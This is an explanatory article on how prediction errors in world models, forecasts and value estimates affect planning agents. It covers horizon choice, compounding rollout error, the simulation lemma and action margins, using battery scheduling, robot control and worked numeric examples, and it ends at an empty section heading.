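# How prediction errors affect AI agents that plan several steps ahead

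## Planning agents, their predictions and the myopic alternative

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. A planning agent predicts where several possible sequences of actions would lead and starts on the one with the best predicted result. Robots that move objects to a target position, controllers that charge and discharge a grid battery, and chess programs all work this way.

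Planning several steps ahead lets an agent prepare for events that it would miss if it decided one step at a time. It also makes the present action depend on more predictions about the future, and these are never quite right. Researchers often judge predictions by their accuracy, but the operator of a battery or a robot cares about how much a given error reduces the actual return.

### The planning loop

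The usual formal model of a planning agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state of its environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes this process as a cycle. The agent's planner evaluates possible futures and chooses an action, and the state changes in a way that depends on that action. The agent then receives a new observation, uses it to correct its estimate of the state, and begins the cycle again.

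An agent's planning horizon, H, is the number of future steps it considers when choosing its current action. A myopic agent picks the action with the best immediate result and ignores all later steps. It is the natural baseline for evaluating a planner.

A horizon excludes all rewards after a fixed step, but many agents also give later rewards gradually less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, and so maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter: about 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99.

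Planners of this kind usually execute only the first part of a plan, observe the result and plan again from there. Control engineers have used this method since the late 1970s and call it model predictive control. In open-loop execution, by contrast, the agent carries out the complete plan without correcting it from new observations. Replanning gives the agent a chance to replace a bad prediction about the distant future before acting on it.

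### Three predictions that can be wrong

Errors can enter a plan through the world model, through external forecasts, or through the estimate of how good the plan's final state is.

A world model predicts the next state from the present state and action. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller built around one. The operator supplies a photograph of the desired final scene. An encoder turns camera images into lists of numerical features, and the world model predicts the features that would follow a candidate action. The system feeds these predicted features back in as input to produce a rollout, a predicted trajectory of H steps. The planner searches for the action sequence that minimises ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, the summed absolute difference between the predicted final features ẑ and the goal features z_g. It samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples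 again near them. In the simulated tests, the robot executes one action and plans again, the same loop used in *RoboJEPA*'s predecessor, *V-JEPA 2* (2025). If the world model mispredicts where the gripper will end up, the planner ranks action sequences by the wrong outcomes. Because each prediction becomes the input to the next, errors can grow along the rollout.

An external forecast concerns something the agent does not influence, such as a price, the weather or demand. de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, simulated a battery that earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Only the prices are uncertain. The controller can calculate the battery's next charge by adding what goes in, after losses, to the present charge and subtracting what comes out. Every three hours it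 receives a new price forecast, computes the schedule with the highest forecast revenue over the next H hours, carries out the first three hours and discards the rest. To control the amount of error, the researchers made the forecasts by adding random errors, larger for later hours, to synthetic "true" prices.

The third input matters because few planners can predict all the way to the end of a task. Most stop earlier and score the state they have reached with a value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward obtainable from there. A chess program, for example, searches some moves ahead and then rates the resulting position. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports a navigation test that depends almost entirely on this score. The direct route to the goal leads over a cliff, and the agent looks only one step ahead, always moving to the predicted position that seems nearest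 to the goal. With distances from an existing learned representation called LeWorldModel, the agent reached none of its goals and fell in 64% of runs, because that representation placed the cell beyond the edge close to the cell before it. With the distances the paper proposes, it reached 87% of its goals and never fell. Those distances placed the cells beyond the edge far from any goal, because no trajectory in the training data returned from there. Although the agent searches only one step, a good score keeps it from being myopic in effect, since the score reflects what can happen in later steps.

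Real systems mix these inputs. RoboJEPA's distance to the goal photograph is a crude value estimate, so a failed grasp could come from a wrong rollout or a misleading distance. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by combining imperfect world models with an exact table of values. Two of its models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but one succeeded in 97% of episodes and the other in 37%.

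### Decision loss, truncation loss and sensitivity

Decision loss is the real return an agent loses because it acted on wrong predictions instead of right ones. Truncation loss is the real return it loses because it ignored what lies beyond its planning horizon. The battery study supplies the quantities needed to measure both. Let P(H) be the controller's revenue with horizon H when it plans on the true prices, and P̃(H) its revenue when it plans on forecasts. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues count revenue at the true prices in both cases, whatever prices the controller expected. If P_max is the highest revenue that planning on true prices yields at any horizon, then

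P_max − P̃(H) = [P_max − P(H)] + [P(H) − P̃(H)].

The first bracket is the truncation loss and the second is the decision loss. As H grows, the truncation loss shrinks, becoming practically zero at a length the study calls the effective planning horizon. How the decision loss changes depends on the forecasts.

Truncation loss can be very large. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (2026) analyses an entrepreneur who chooses between activities on the way to a milestone that pays a reward. The myopic policy always picks the most cost-effective activity. Near the lower boundary that the firm must avoid, this policy runs a fair risk of hitting it, and can fall short of the best policy by an amount arbitrarily close to the entire reward. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) warns that myopic investment models used in long-term energy planning risk locking in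 undesirable energy systems, but also that models with perfect foresight have unrealistic expectations built in.

Even correct information about a more distant future does not always raise the return. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (2026) considers a plant operator who adjusts output to back up a wind farm. If a perfect forecast covers every hour up to the horizon, extending the horizon cannot lower the forecast's value, because the longer forecast includes everything in the shorter one. But a perfect forecast of only the sixth hour can be worth less than a perfect forecast of the next hour, because the present adjustment depends mostly on the next hour.

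Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three saved versions of a world model on one navigation task. Their one-step errors (the difference between the predicted and the true next state) were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, relative to the error of assuming that nothing moves. The least accurate version reached its goal in 54% of episodes, and the other two in 12% and 20%. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found practically no correlation (r = −0.010) between one-step error and success across fifteen saved versions of a model for a block-pushing task. However, the errors of those versions spanned only 15%, and the first round of training, which cut the error by 32%, also improved planning.

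Sensitivity is how much decision loss changes when prediction error changes. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) studies an investor who trades on forecast returns and pays trading costs. The loss there is quadratic in the forecast error, so halving the error quarters the loss, and small errors cause almost no loss. In other tasks, the loss stays at zero as the error grows, then jumps.

### One stored unit

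An agent owns one stored unit of a good and can sell it for 10 today, 14 tomorrow or 20 on day three. The myopic agent compares 10 today with nothing today, and sells. A planner with a three-day horizon and correct forecasts waits and gets 20, so the myopic agent's truncation loss is 10.

Suppose the forecast for day three is wrong but the true price is still 20. The planner waits for day three as long as the forecast exceeds tomorrow's price of 14, so it loses nothing if the forecast is up to 6 too low. If the forecast is lower than that, the planner sells tomorrow and its decision loss jumps from 0 to 6. The loss stays at 6 however low the forecast goes, and the planner still gets 4 more than the myopic agent. A forecast that is too high causes no loss, because waiting is the right decision anyway.

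Overestimates cause losses when the true price is low. If the true price on day three is 4 but the forecast is 20, the best choice is to sell tomorrow at 14. A planner that never revises its plan waits until day three and gets 4, which is a decision loss of 10 and less than the myopic agent gets. If a corrected forecast arrives tomorrow, a planner that uses it sells immediately and gets 14.

| True price, day three | Forecast made today | Myopic agent | Planner that never revises | Planner with a corrected forecast tomorrow |
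|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The correction helps because waiting keeps the choice open. An agent that has already sold gains nothing from better forecasts.

Discounting changes these margins. With γ = 0.8, the three sales are worth 10, 11.2 and 12.8 in today's terms. The planner still waits for day three, but if its forecast of the day-three price is more than 2.5 too low, it now sells on day two, at a discounted loss of 1.6. With γ = 0.7, the values are 10, 9.8 and 9.8, so the planner sells today, as the myopic agent does.

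Whether the planner does better than the myopic agent depends on how much truncation loss looking ahead removes and how much decision loss it adds. If the forecast is correct, looking ahead removes a truncation loss of 10 and adds no decision loss. If the true price is 4 and there is no revision, it removes a truncation loss of 4 and adds a decision loss of 10.

### Why low sensitivity is not enough

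The myopic agent gets 10 in every row of the table. It uses no forecasts, so its sensitivity to forecast errors is zero. It still performs worst in two of the three rows.

Computer scientists call the general form of this problem one-max search. A trader sees prices one at a time, each between 1 and a known ceiling θ, and can accept only one. The choice is final, and a trader who accepts none gets 1. Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* that, without a forecast, the best deterministic rule accepts the first price above √θ and guarantees a fraction 1/√θ of the highest price. With a ceiling of 64, the threshold is 8, so the rule would sell the stored unit at today's price of 10. It guarantees one eighth of the highest price.

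With a forecast of the highest price, the trader can do better, but only by giving up part of that guarantee. Consistency (c) is the fraction of the best price secured under a perfect forecast, and robustness (r) is the fraction secured under an arbitrarily bad one. The best attainable pairs satisfy c × r × θ = 1. With θ = 64, a rule that secures half the best price when the forecast is right can guarantee only 1/32 of it when the forecast is wrong. A rule that secures the full best price when the forecast is right can guarantee only 1/64 otherwise, which the trader could get by accepting any price.

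A third property, smoothness, requires that performance decline gradually as the forecast error grows. One earlier rule achieved the best trade-off between consistency and robustness but lacked smoothness. An arbitrarily small error could reduce its performance to the worst-case guarantee because its acceptance threshold had a jump. Benomar and colleagues removed the jump and kept the trade-off, so this degree of fragility came from the rule rather than from the use of forecasts.

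A learned planner can also choose more consistently without reaching its goal more often. In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's position, its goal and 300 candidate plans fixed, changed parts of the scene that the agent does not control, and checked whether the planner still preferred the same first action. With one method of scoring plans, the planner kept the same first action in 90% of cases, compared with 40% for the standard method. In a separate test, the agent reached its goal in 6 of 50 episodes with the steadier method and in 10 of 50 with the standard one. The extra steadiness brought no extra success, although the four-episode gap could be chance and the disturbance was a change of scene rather than a forecast error.

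### When a longer view pays

Some tasks barely need planning. Zholus and colleagues found that a robot arm can reach a position in free space by moving toward it at every step. When they put a kitchen appliance in the way, the arm had to plan a detour, which required both a long horizon and a good enough world model. Even with a longer horizon, their smaller models mostly failed and left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

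In other tests, planning further ahead reduced performance. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the horizon of a trained planner on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps, and at 20 steps the return on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default of 6. In one of the battery simulations, the best horizon fell from 26 hours with nearly perfect forecasts to 5 hours with the worst ones, although revenue often changes so little near its peak that the exact best horizon matters little.

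The benefit of planning also depends on the quality of the alternative. *MA-WAM* (2026) compared planning with a reactive policy, which responds to the present observation without comparing futures, in teams of agents trained on recorded data. In 8 of 9 tasks, the relative gain from planning was larger when the data were poorer. Planning can thus improve a weak policy a great deal, but it can also be unnecessary in open space, and it can do harm at 20 steps where it helped at 6.

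## How one-step errors compound in predicted states and values

A world model that predicts the next state well can still predict the tenth state badly, because each step of a rollout carries forward earlier errors and adds its own. How fast the total error grows depends on the size of the one-step error and on whether the environment shrinks or widens small differences between states.

### The state-error recursion

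Let s_k be the real state after k steps and ŝ_k the state in the rollout. Both start from the same state and follow the same sequence of actions. Let e(k) be the distance between them, so e(0) = 0. Let ε be the world model's largest one-step error along the rollout. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics, which is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both.

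Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, derive the growth of e(k) by considering where the real dynamics would take the predicted state ŝ_k. That point lies within ε of the model's next prediction, because the model is off by at most ε in a single step. It also lies within L·e(k) of the real next state, because one real step stretches the existing gap by at most L. Adding the two distances gives

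e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε.

The bound is ε after one step and ε + Lε after two. After H steps it is

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εH when L = 1.

A heated room has L below 1. If the planner overestimates the temperature by a degree, the error shrinks over time because a warmer room loses heat faster. The charge of a battery without self-discharge has L = 1. A controller that overestimates the charge by one kilowatt-hour now will still overestimate it by that amount tonight. A broom balanced on a fingertip has L above 1 because a small difference in tilt becomes a large one within a second.

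With ε = 0.01, the bound after 10 steps is 0.065 for L = 0.9, 0.10 for L = 1 and 0.26 for L = 1.2. After 20 steps, it is 0.088, 0.20 and 1.87, respectively. For L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.10, however long the rollout. For L = 1.2, it grows about sevenfold between steps 10 and 20.

Halving ε halves the bound at any fixed horizon, but L determines how much farther the planner can look ahead within the same error tolerance. With L = 1, it can look twice as many steps ahead. With L = 1.2, a planner that could look 10 steps ahead can now look about 13 steps ahead, because the growth in error cancels the improvement within three or four steps.

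### Constant bias and independent noise

The recursion assumes that every new error points in the worst direction. A model that underestimates friction comes close to this, since it places a sliding object slightly too far along at every step. Errors that change direction from step to step partly cancel.

The difference is easiest to see when L = 1 and the state is a single number. If the model errs by +0.01 at every step, the error after H steps is 0.01 × H. If the errors are instead independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, their variances add, so the total error has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √H. After 100 steps, the constant bias produces an error of 1.0, while the independent noise typically produces an error of about 0.1.

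For other values of L, the dynamics multiply each error by L at every later step, so the variance of the total error is σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(H−1))), where σ is the standard deviation of each one-step error. The table compares the two cases for one-step errors of size 0.01.

| Stretch per step, L | Constant bias, 10 steps | Constant bias, 20 steps | Independent noise, 10 steps | Independent noise, 20 steps |
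|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 0.092 | 0.58 |

Cancellation helps most when L = 1, where it makes the total error grow with √H instead of H. When L = 1.2, the total still grows exponentially even with cancellation. The noisy total stays about a third of the biased one, because the earliest errors have had the most time to grow and the later ones are too small to cancel them.

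Errors in learned world models are probably closer to a consistent bias than their random appearance suggests. A deterministic network makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, so a rollout that stays among similar states keeps adding similar errors.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. L is the largest factor by which differences can grow in one step anywhere in the state space, but a real trajectory may spend most of its time where differences shrink. For L = 1.2 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives an error bound of more than 4 million after 100 steps, which is useless if the real and predicted states both stay between −1 and 1 and so can never differ by more than 2.

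The recursion applies to predictions that a model feeds back into itself, not to external forecasts such as the prices in the battery simulations. External forecasts can also get worse further into the future, but how quickly depends on the forecasting method, not on the dynamics that the agent controls.

### From wrong states to wrong values

An agent ranks plans by predicted reward, so a state error matters only through the rewards that follow from it. Suppose that the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between states. The error in the predicted discounted return is then at most the sum of γ^k·e(k) over all steps. If γL is below 1, this sum is at most

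εγ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.47 for L = 0.9 and 0.90 for L = 1. For L = 1.2 it has no finite limit, because the error bound grows by about 20% per step and discounting removes only 10%. The sum is finite only when γL < 1.

Many environments have no natural distance between states. For example, a machine either works or is broken, and a model of it predicts the probability of each state. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, applies to such environments. It limits how far a policy's value in the world model can differ from its value in reality. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

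Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. Let ε_T be the transition error: add up the absolute differences between the true and the predicted probability of each possible next state, and take the largest such total over all states. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give, the lemma is

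|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²),

where V is the real value and V̂ the value in the model.

The usual proof is another recursion. Let D be the largest value error in any state. One step contributes a reward error of at most ε_R. It also puts some probability on the wrong next states. A transition error of 0.1 means that 5% of the probability is misplaced, since the summed difference counts each misplaced portion twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. At worst, that portion moves from a state with the highest possible value to a state worth nothing, which costs γ(ε_T/2)/(1−γ). The remaining error is the value error in the next state, discounted once. Therefore

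D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma. The inequality has the same form as the state-error recursion, with γ in the place of L.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the transition error term grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), while the reward error term grows only in proportion to it. The transition term grows faster because a wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong state for all the steps that follow, whereas a wrong reward affects only one step.

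### The tight bound

For long horizons, the older bound gives impossibly large errors. With a transition error of 0.1, no reward error and γ = 0.99, it allows a value error of 495, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr traced the excess to double counting. At every step, the recursion counts another 5% of the total probability as misplaced, including probability it has already counted. This count reaches 100% after 20 steps and keeps growing.

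Their proof tracks the overlap between the real and the predicted distribution over states. For each state, take the smaller of its two probabilities, then add these up. The overlap is 1 when the distributions agree completely and 0 when they have no state in common. At the start it is 1, because the real process and the rollout begin in the same state. From any one state, the true and predicted next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2. So at least this fraction of the present overlap survives each step, and after t steps the overlap is at least

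(1 − ε_T/2)^t.

With ε_T = 0.1, at least 60% of the probability still overlaps after 10 steps, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. On the overlapping part, the model errs only in the reward, by at most ε_R per step. On the rest, it can err by at most the whole reward of 1. Adding up the discounted errors gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

When the reward error is zero and both bounds are written as fractions of the maximum value, the tight bound is x/(1+x), where x is the older bound. The two are nearly equal for small errors, which is why Lobel and Parr could recover the older bound as the linear approximation of theirs. For large errors, the tight bound levels off below 100% of the maximum value.

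| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Older bound, ε_T = 0.1 | Tight bound, ε_T = 0.1 | Tight bound, ε_T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 45% | 31% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495% | 83% | 33% |

(Percentages of the maximum value, with no reward error.)

At γ = 0.99, making the model ten times more accurate lowers the bound only from 83% to 33%. In the worst case, the first small errors remove most of the reliability of a long-horizon value prediction, and further errors add comparatively little.

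The same pattern holds for an agent that plans over exactly H steps without discounting. Lobel and Parr's bound for this case, again with ε_T = 0.1 and no reward error, is 2.0 out of a possible 10 for a 10-step plan, 7.2 out of 20 for a 20-step plan and 80 out of 100 for a 100-step plan. A reward error of 0.1 would mean a loss of 10% of the maximum at each of these lengths.

No better general bound exists, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it exactly. For example, a machine that earns 1 at every step and never breaks is worth 100 when γ = 0.99. Suppose the world model wrongly gives it a 5% chance of breaking permanently at each step, which is a transition error of 0.1. In the model, the machine is worth only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 16.8. The false risk of breakdown acts like extra discounting, lowering the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.94 and shortening the effective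 horizon from 100 steps to 17.

### At most twice the value error

The value error in this example is 83, but an agent that owns only this machine loses nothing, because it has no other choice. Suppose the agent could also choose a second machine that yields 0.2 at every step, never breaks, and is modeled correctly. The second machine is worth 20, and the planner values the first at only 16.8, so it picks the second and suffers a decision loss of 80. If the second machine yields 0.15 instead, it is worth 15, so the planner keeps the first machine and the decision loss is zero, even though the model's errors are the same.

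Value error therefore does not determine decision loss, but it does limit it. Let π* be the policy that is best in reality and π̂ the policy that is best in the model. The decision loss is V(π*) − V(π̂). Adding and subtracting the values of both policies in the model splits the loss into three parts:

[V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the best policy's value, and the last is how much it overestimates the value of the chosen policy, π̂. Neither can exceed the largest value error. The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ is the best policy in the model. So the decision loss is at most twice the largest value error.

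The factor of two arises when the errors point in opposite directions. Suppose one policy is truly worth 60 and another 40.2, and the model's value estimates are never off by more than 10. The model may estimate the first at 50.1 and the second at 50.2. The planner then picks the second and loses 19.8. If the model had underestimated both by 10, the ranking would have stayed the same and the planner would have lost nothing.

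This guarantee is of little use for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and a transition error of 0.1, it limits the loss to twice the tight bound, or 166, but no agent can lose more than 100. The argument also assumes that the planner finds the best policy in the model. If it finds one that scores δ less in the model, the limit on the decision loss rises by δ.

### Errors on average and errors everywhere

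The lemma requires the transition error to stay below ε_T for every state and action, which nobody can check for a learned model of a complex environment. Developers instead measure the average error on recorded data, and Luo and colleagues name this mismatch as a limitation of the lemma.

They also present a version for average errors, with one term for the model's average error on the data and another for the distance between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. If rewards are at most 1 and ε_π is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the two policies in any state, the second term is 2√2·√ε_π/(1−γ)².

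The second term grows very quickly. With γ = 0.9, the maximum value is 10, and this term alone exceeds 10 unless ε_π is below 0.00125. If the recorded agent chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, the bound would guarantee nothing once the new policy chose one of them more than about 52.5% of the time. A planner is meant to find better behaviour than the recorded behaviour, so it will usually differ from it by more than this. The planner may still perform well, but the average error on the data no longer guarantees it.

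*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes how a model can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition. An agent that optimises inside the model can learn to visit that transition repeatedly, and the average accuracy then comes from states that the agent no longer visits.

Dann and colleagues also show that a model can predict values perfectly even if it predicts states poorly. In their example, a television shows static in the background of the environment. A model that leaves out the static mispredicts what the agent will see at every step, but it gives the correct value for every policy because the static affects neither the rewards nor anything that leads to them.

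### Rollouts with and without layer normalisation

The bounds describe the worst case. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) measured what happens in practice over long rollouts. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data and so cannot correct a bad rollout by acting and observing the result.

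Ni and colleagues use world models that are neural networks trained to predict the change from one state to the next. Each network converts the state and action into a vector of k features, and a final set of weights W turns these features into the predicted change. They added layer normalisation, a standard operation that recentres and rescales the features so that the vector's length is always √k. For any input, the predicted change then cannot exceed √k·‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the size of the weights. Over H steps, the predicted state can move at most H times that far, so this limit grows in proportion to H, whereas growth could otherwise be exponential.

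To test the effect, they trained models on recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and generated 200 rollouts. They removed the usual safeguards and ended a rollout early only when its numbers became too large for the computer to represent. Without layer normalisation, the predicted states diverged after about 10 steps and the errors exploded. Layer normalisation kept the predicted states bounded and the reward predictions stable, and the state errors grew far less.

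The robot, the data and the L of the real dynamics were the same in both conditions, so the explosion must have come from the models. This is clearer if the error is split using where the model would take the real state, instead of where the real dynamics would take the predicted state. The recursion keeps its form, but L now measures how much the model stretches differences between states, and ε has to hold only at states that really occur. Training data constrain a network at recorded states but leave it largely unconstrained elsewhere, so the network can stretch differences that the real robot would not. Luo and colleagues report that earlier researchers addressed this problem by directly constraining the model's Lipschitz constant.

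Layer normalisation limits how far a prediction can drift, but the prediction can still be wrong. This experiment also measured predictions, not returns. The study's best evidence on returns comes from varying the length of the rollouts on which the agent trained. Ni and colleagues used 100 world models and stopped a rollout when the models disagreed by more than a set limit. Disagreement was a good warning sign. Its rank correlation with the accumulated error was 0.80 in the HalfCheetah test.

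The most permissive limit stopped rollouts at the largest disagreement in the recorded data and gave an average score of 80.1 on 12 simulated locomotion tasks. Stopping at the 99th percentile gave 45.1, and stopping at the 90th gave 22.5. Under the most permissive limit, rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. Luo and colleagues had said that researchers kept rollouts below about 10 steps because of compounding error.

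The agents that trained on longer rollouts earned more reward, even though errors had more opportunity to accumulate. The shorter rollouts relied more heavily on a learned value estimate, which was much too high. Errors did compound, but in these tasks that was a smaller problem than the inflated value estimate. However, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, which an offline agent could not do. On a set of maze tasks, their method averaged 28.8, while the best competing method that used a world model averaged 64.9.

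### Predicting a block of actions at once

Another way to reduce compounding is to make fewer predictions. A block model takes the current state and the next n actions and directly predicts the state n steps later. With n = 10, a 100-step rollout feeds a prediction back into the model 9 times instead of 99.

The state-error recursion shows when predicting in blocks lowers the error bound. If a block model makes an error of at most ε_n per call, its error after H steps is at most ε_n(L^H − 1)/(L^n − 1). This is lower than the one-step model's bound if ε_n is smaller than ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1), the most error the one-step model can accumulate over one block. For n = 10, this threshold is 6.5ε when L = 0.9 and 26ε when L = 1.2. Block models can therefore help most where the dynamics amplify differences between states. However, Luo and colleagues note that the dynamics over several steps can be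 much more complex than over one, so each prediction is harder to learn.

In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) trained models with action blocks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 steps on a robot-arm puzzle. They measured each model's squared prediction error along a recorded 100-step trajectory. The one-step model's error diverged, and longer blocks reduced the error substantially.

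Longer blocks improved the policies only up to a point. Park and colleagues trained agents with the same four block lengths on a task with two cubes and a much longer one with eight. Without blocks, the agent sometimes solved the two-cube task but never the eight-cube task. A suitable block length raised success on both, but blocks that were too long lowered it again. They measured prediction error on the puzzle and success on the cubes, so the comparison between the two is indirect. A longer block also changes the policy as well as the model, because the policy must choose all n actions from a single observed state.

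Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated humanoid robots, with much shorter blocks. Their model predicts every intermediate state of the block in one call. Its prediction error was consistently lower than that of a one-step model, whose error grew much faster along the rollout. But the block model's error also grew with block length. The agents performed best with blocks of 2 and 4 steps and worse with blocks of 5.

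When Song and colleagues replaced the block model with a one-step model and kept the rest of the agent, the score fell from 954 to 22 for walking and from 629 to 10 for running. Prediction error probably explains only part of this drop. The agent learns by calculating how a change in its actions would alter the predicted rewards, and with a one-step model it must trace that effect back through every step of the rollout. This calculation multiplies one stretch factor per step, much as the error recursion does, so the learning signal can explode or vanish. Song and colleagues attribute the poor scores to this instability.

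Park and colleagues' comparison with other methods separates the effect of the model from the effect of how it is used. Their agent learns a policy and a value estimate from rollouts of the block model. Another method, F-MPC, also learns a block model, but uses it to plan when it has to act, with a value estimate based on the recorded behaviour. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Block model, learned policy | Block model, planning (F-MPC) | Best method without a world model |
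|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 100 | 37 | 95 |
| Eight cubes | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| Small puzzle (3×3) | 100 | 12 | 100 |
| Large puzzle (4×5) | 99 | 0 | 91 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 36 | 18 | 98 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 82 |

In the mazes, methods without a world model easily outperformed those with one. Park and colleagues attribute this to contact between the robot's body and the ground. A tiny difference in position can determine whether a foot touches down or just misses, and the resulting motions differ abruptly. At such a jump, no finite L exists, so the state-error recursion gives no bound. Block models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

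On the large puzzle, the agent with the learned policy succeeded in 99% of attempts and F-MPC succeeded in none, although neither used one-step rollouts. Lower compounding error was evidently not enough for F-MPC to choose good actions.

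## Which prediction errors change the chosen action

A planner uses its predictions only to rank the available actions. If the best action still ranks first despite a prediction error, the agent does what it would have done with perfect predictions. An error therefore causes decision loss only when it puts a worse action first, so a small error can cause more loss than a large one.

### The action margin

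Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The action margin in a state, which researchers usually call the action gap, is the difference in Q between the best and second-best actions. On day two of the stored-unit example, selling brings 14 and waiting brings 20, so the margin is 6, which is why the planner could tolerate a forecast up to 6 too low.

The earlier limit of twice the value error also applies to single choices. If every estimate of Q is off by at most ε, a wrong choice loses at most 2ε in value, and the agent is certain to choose the best action when that action's true Q-value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε.

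In a single state with two actions, the worst-case loss is zero until the error in each action's predicted value reaches half the margin, the difference between their true values. The loss then jumps to the full margin. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) describe in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* how a larger margin makes the agent less likely to choose the worse action but increases the loss when it does.

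The expected loss across states depends on how common small margins are. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a margin between 0 and ε is at most proportional to ε^ζ, so a larger ζ means fewer states with small margins. Since the planner can choose a worse action only where the margin is below 2ε, and loses at most 2ε there, the expected loss is at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ).

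The table compares two tasks, each with two actions per state and an average margin of 0.5. The margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first task (ζ = 1) and are all 0.5 in the second.

| Largest error in Q | Worst average loss per decision, margins from 0 to 1 | Worst average loss per decision, all margins 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

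When the margins between the best action and the next best are evenly spread, doubling the prediction error quadruples the loss, as in the portfolio problem with trading costs. If the margins are all equal, the loss stays at zero until the error is large enough to change the chosen action, and then it jumps.

The margin is the value an agent loses by making one wrong choice and then acting optimally. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) argues that it therefore does not measure the difference between two whole policies. An agent that repeats the same mistake at every step can lose 1/(1−γ) times the margin. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 can become a total loss of 1.0.

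Small margins are common in tasks that give a reward only at the end. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and can step towards it or away from it. With γ = 0.99, the margin between the two actions is 0.020 next to the goal and 0.018 twelve steps away. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.75 next to the goal and 0.0004 twelve steps away, so errors of 0.001 can send the agent the wrong way once it is ten or more steps from the goal. This mistake barely reduces the discounted return, but an operator who counts goals reached would see the agent fail completely.

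*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes that low discount factors often lead to poor results because the margins become too unequal across states, as they do in the goal example. Its experiments contradicted the common explanation that the margins become too small, and also the idea that they become too small relative to the values. Designers can also widen the margins directly. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the equation for computing Q to increase the margins while preserving the best policy, and reports significantly better performance when the value estimates are approximate.

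### Wrong about the world, right about the choice

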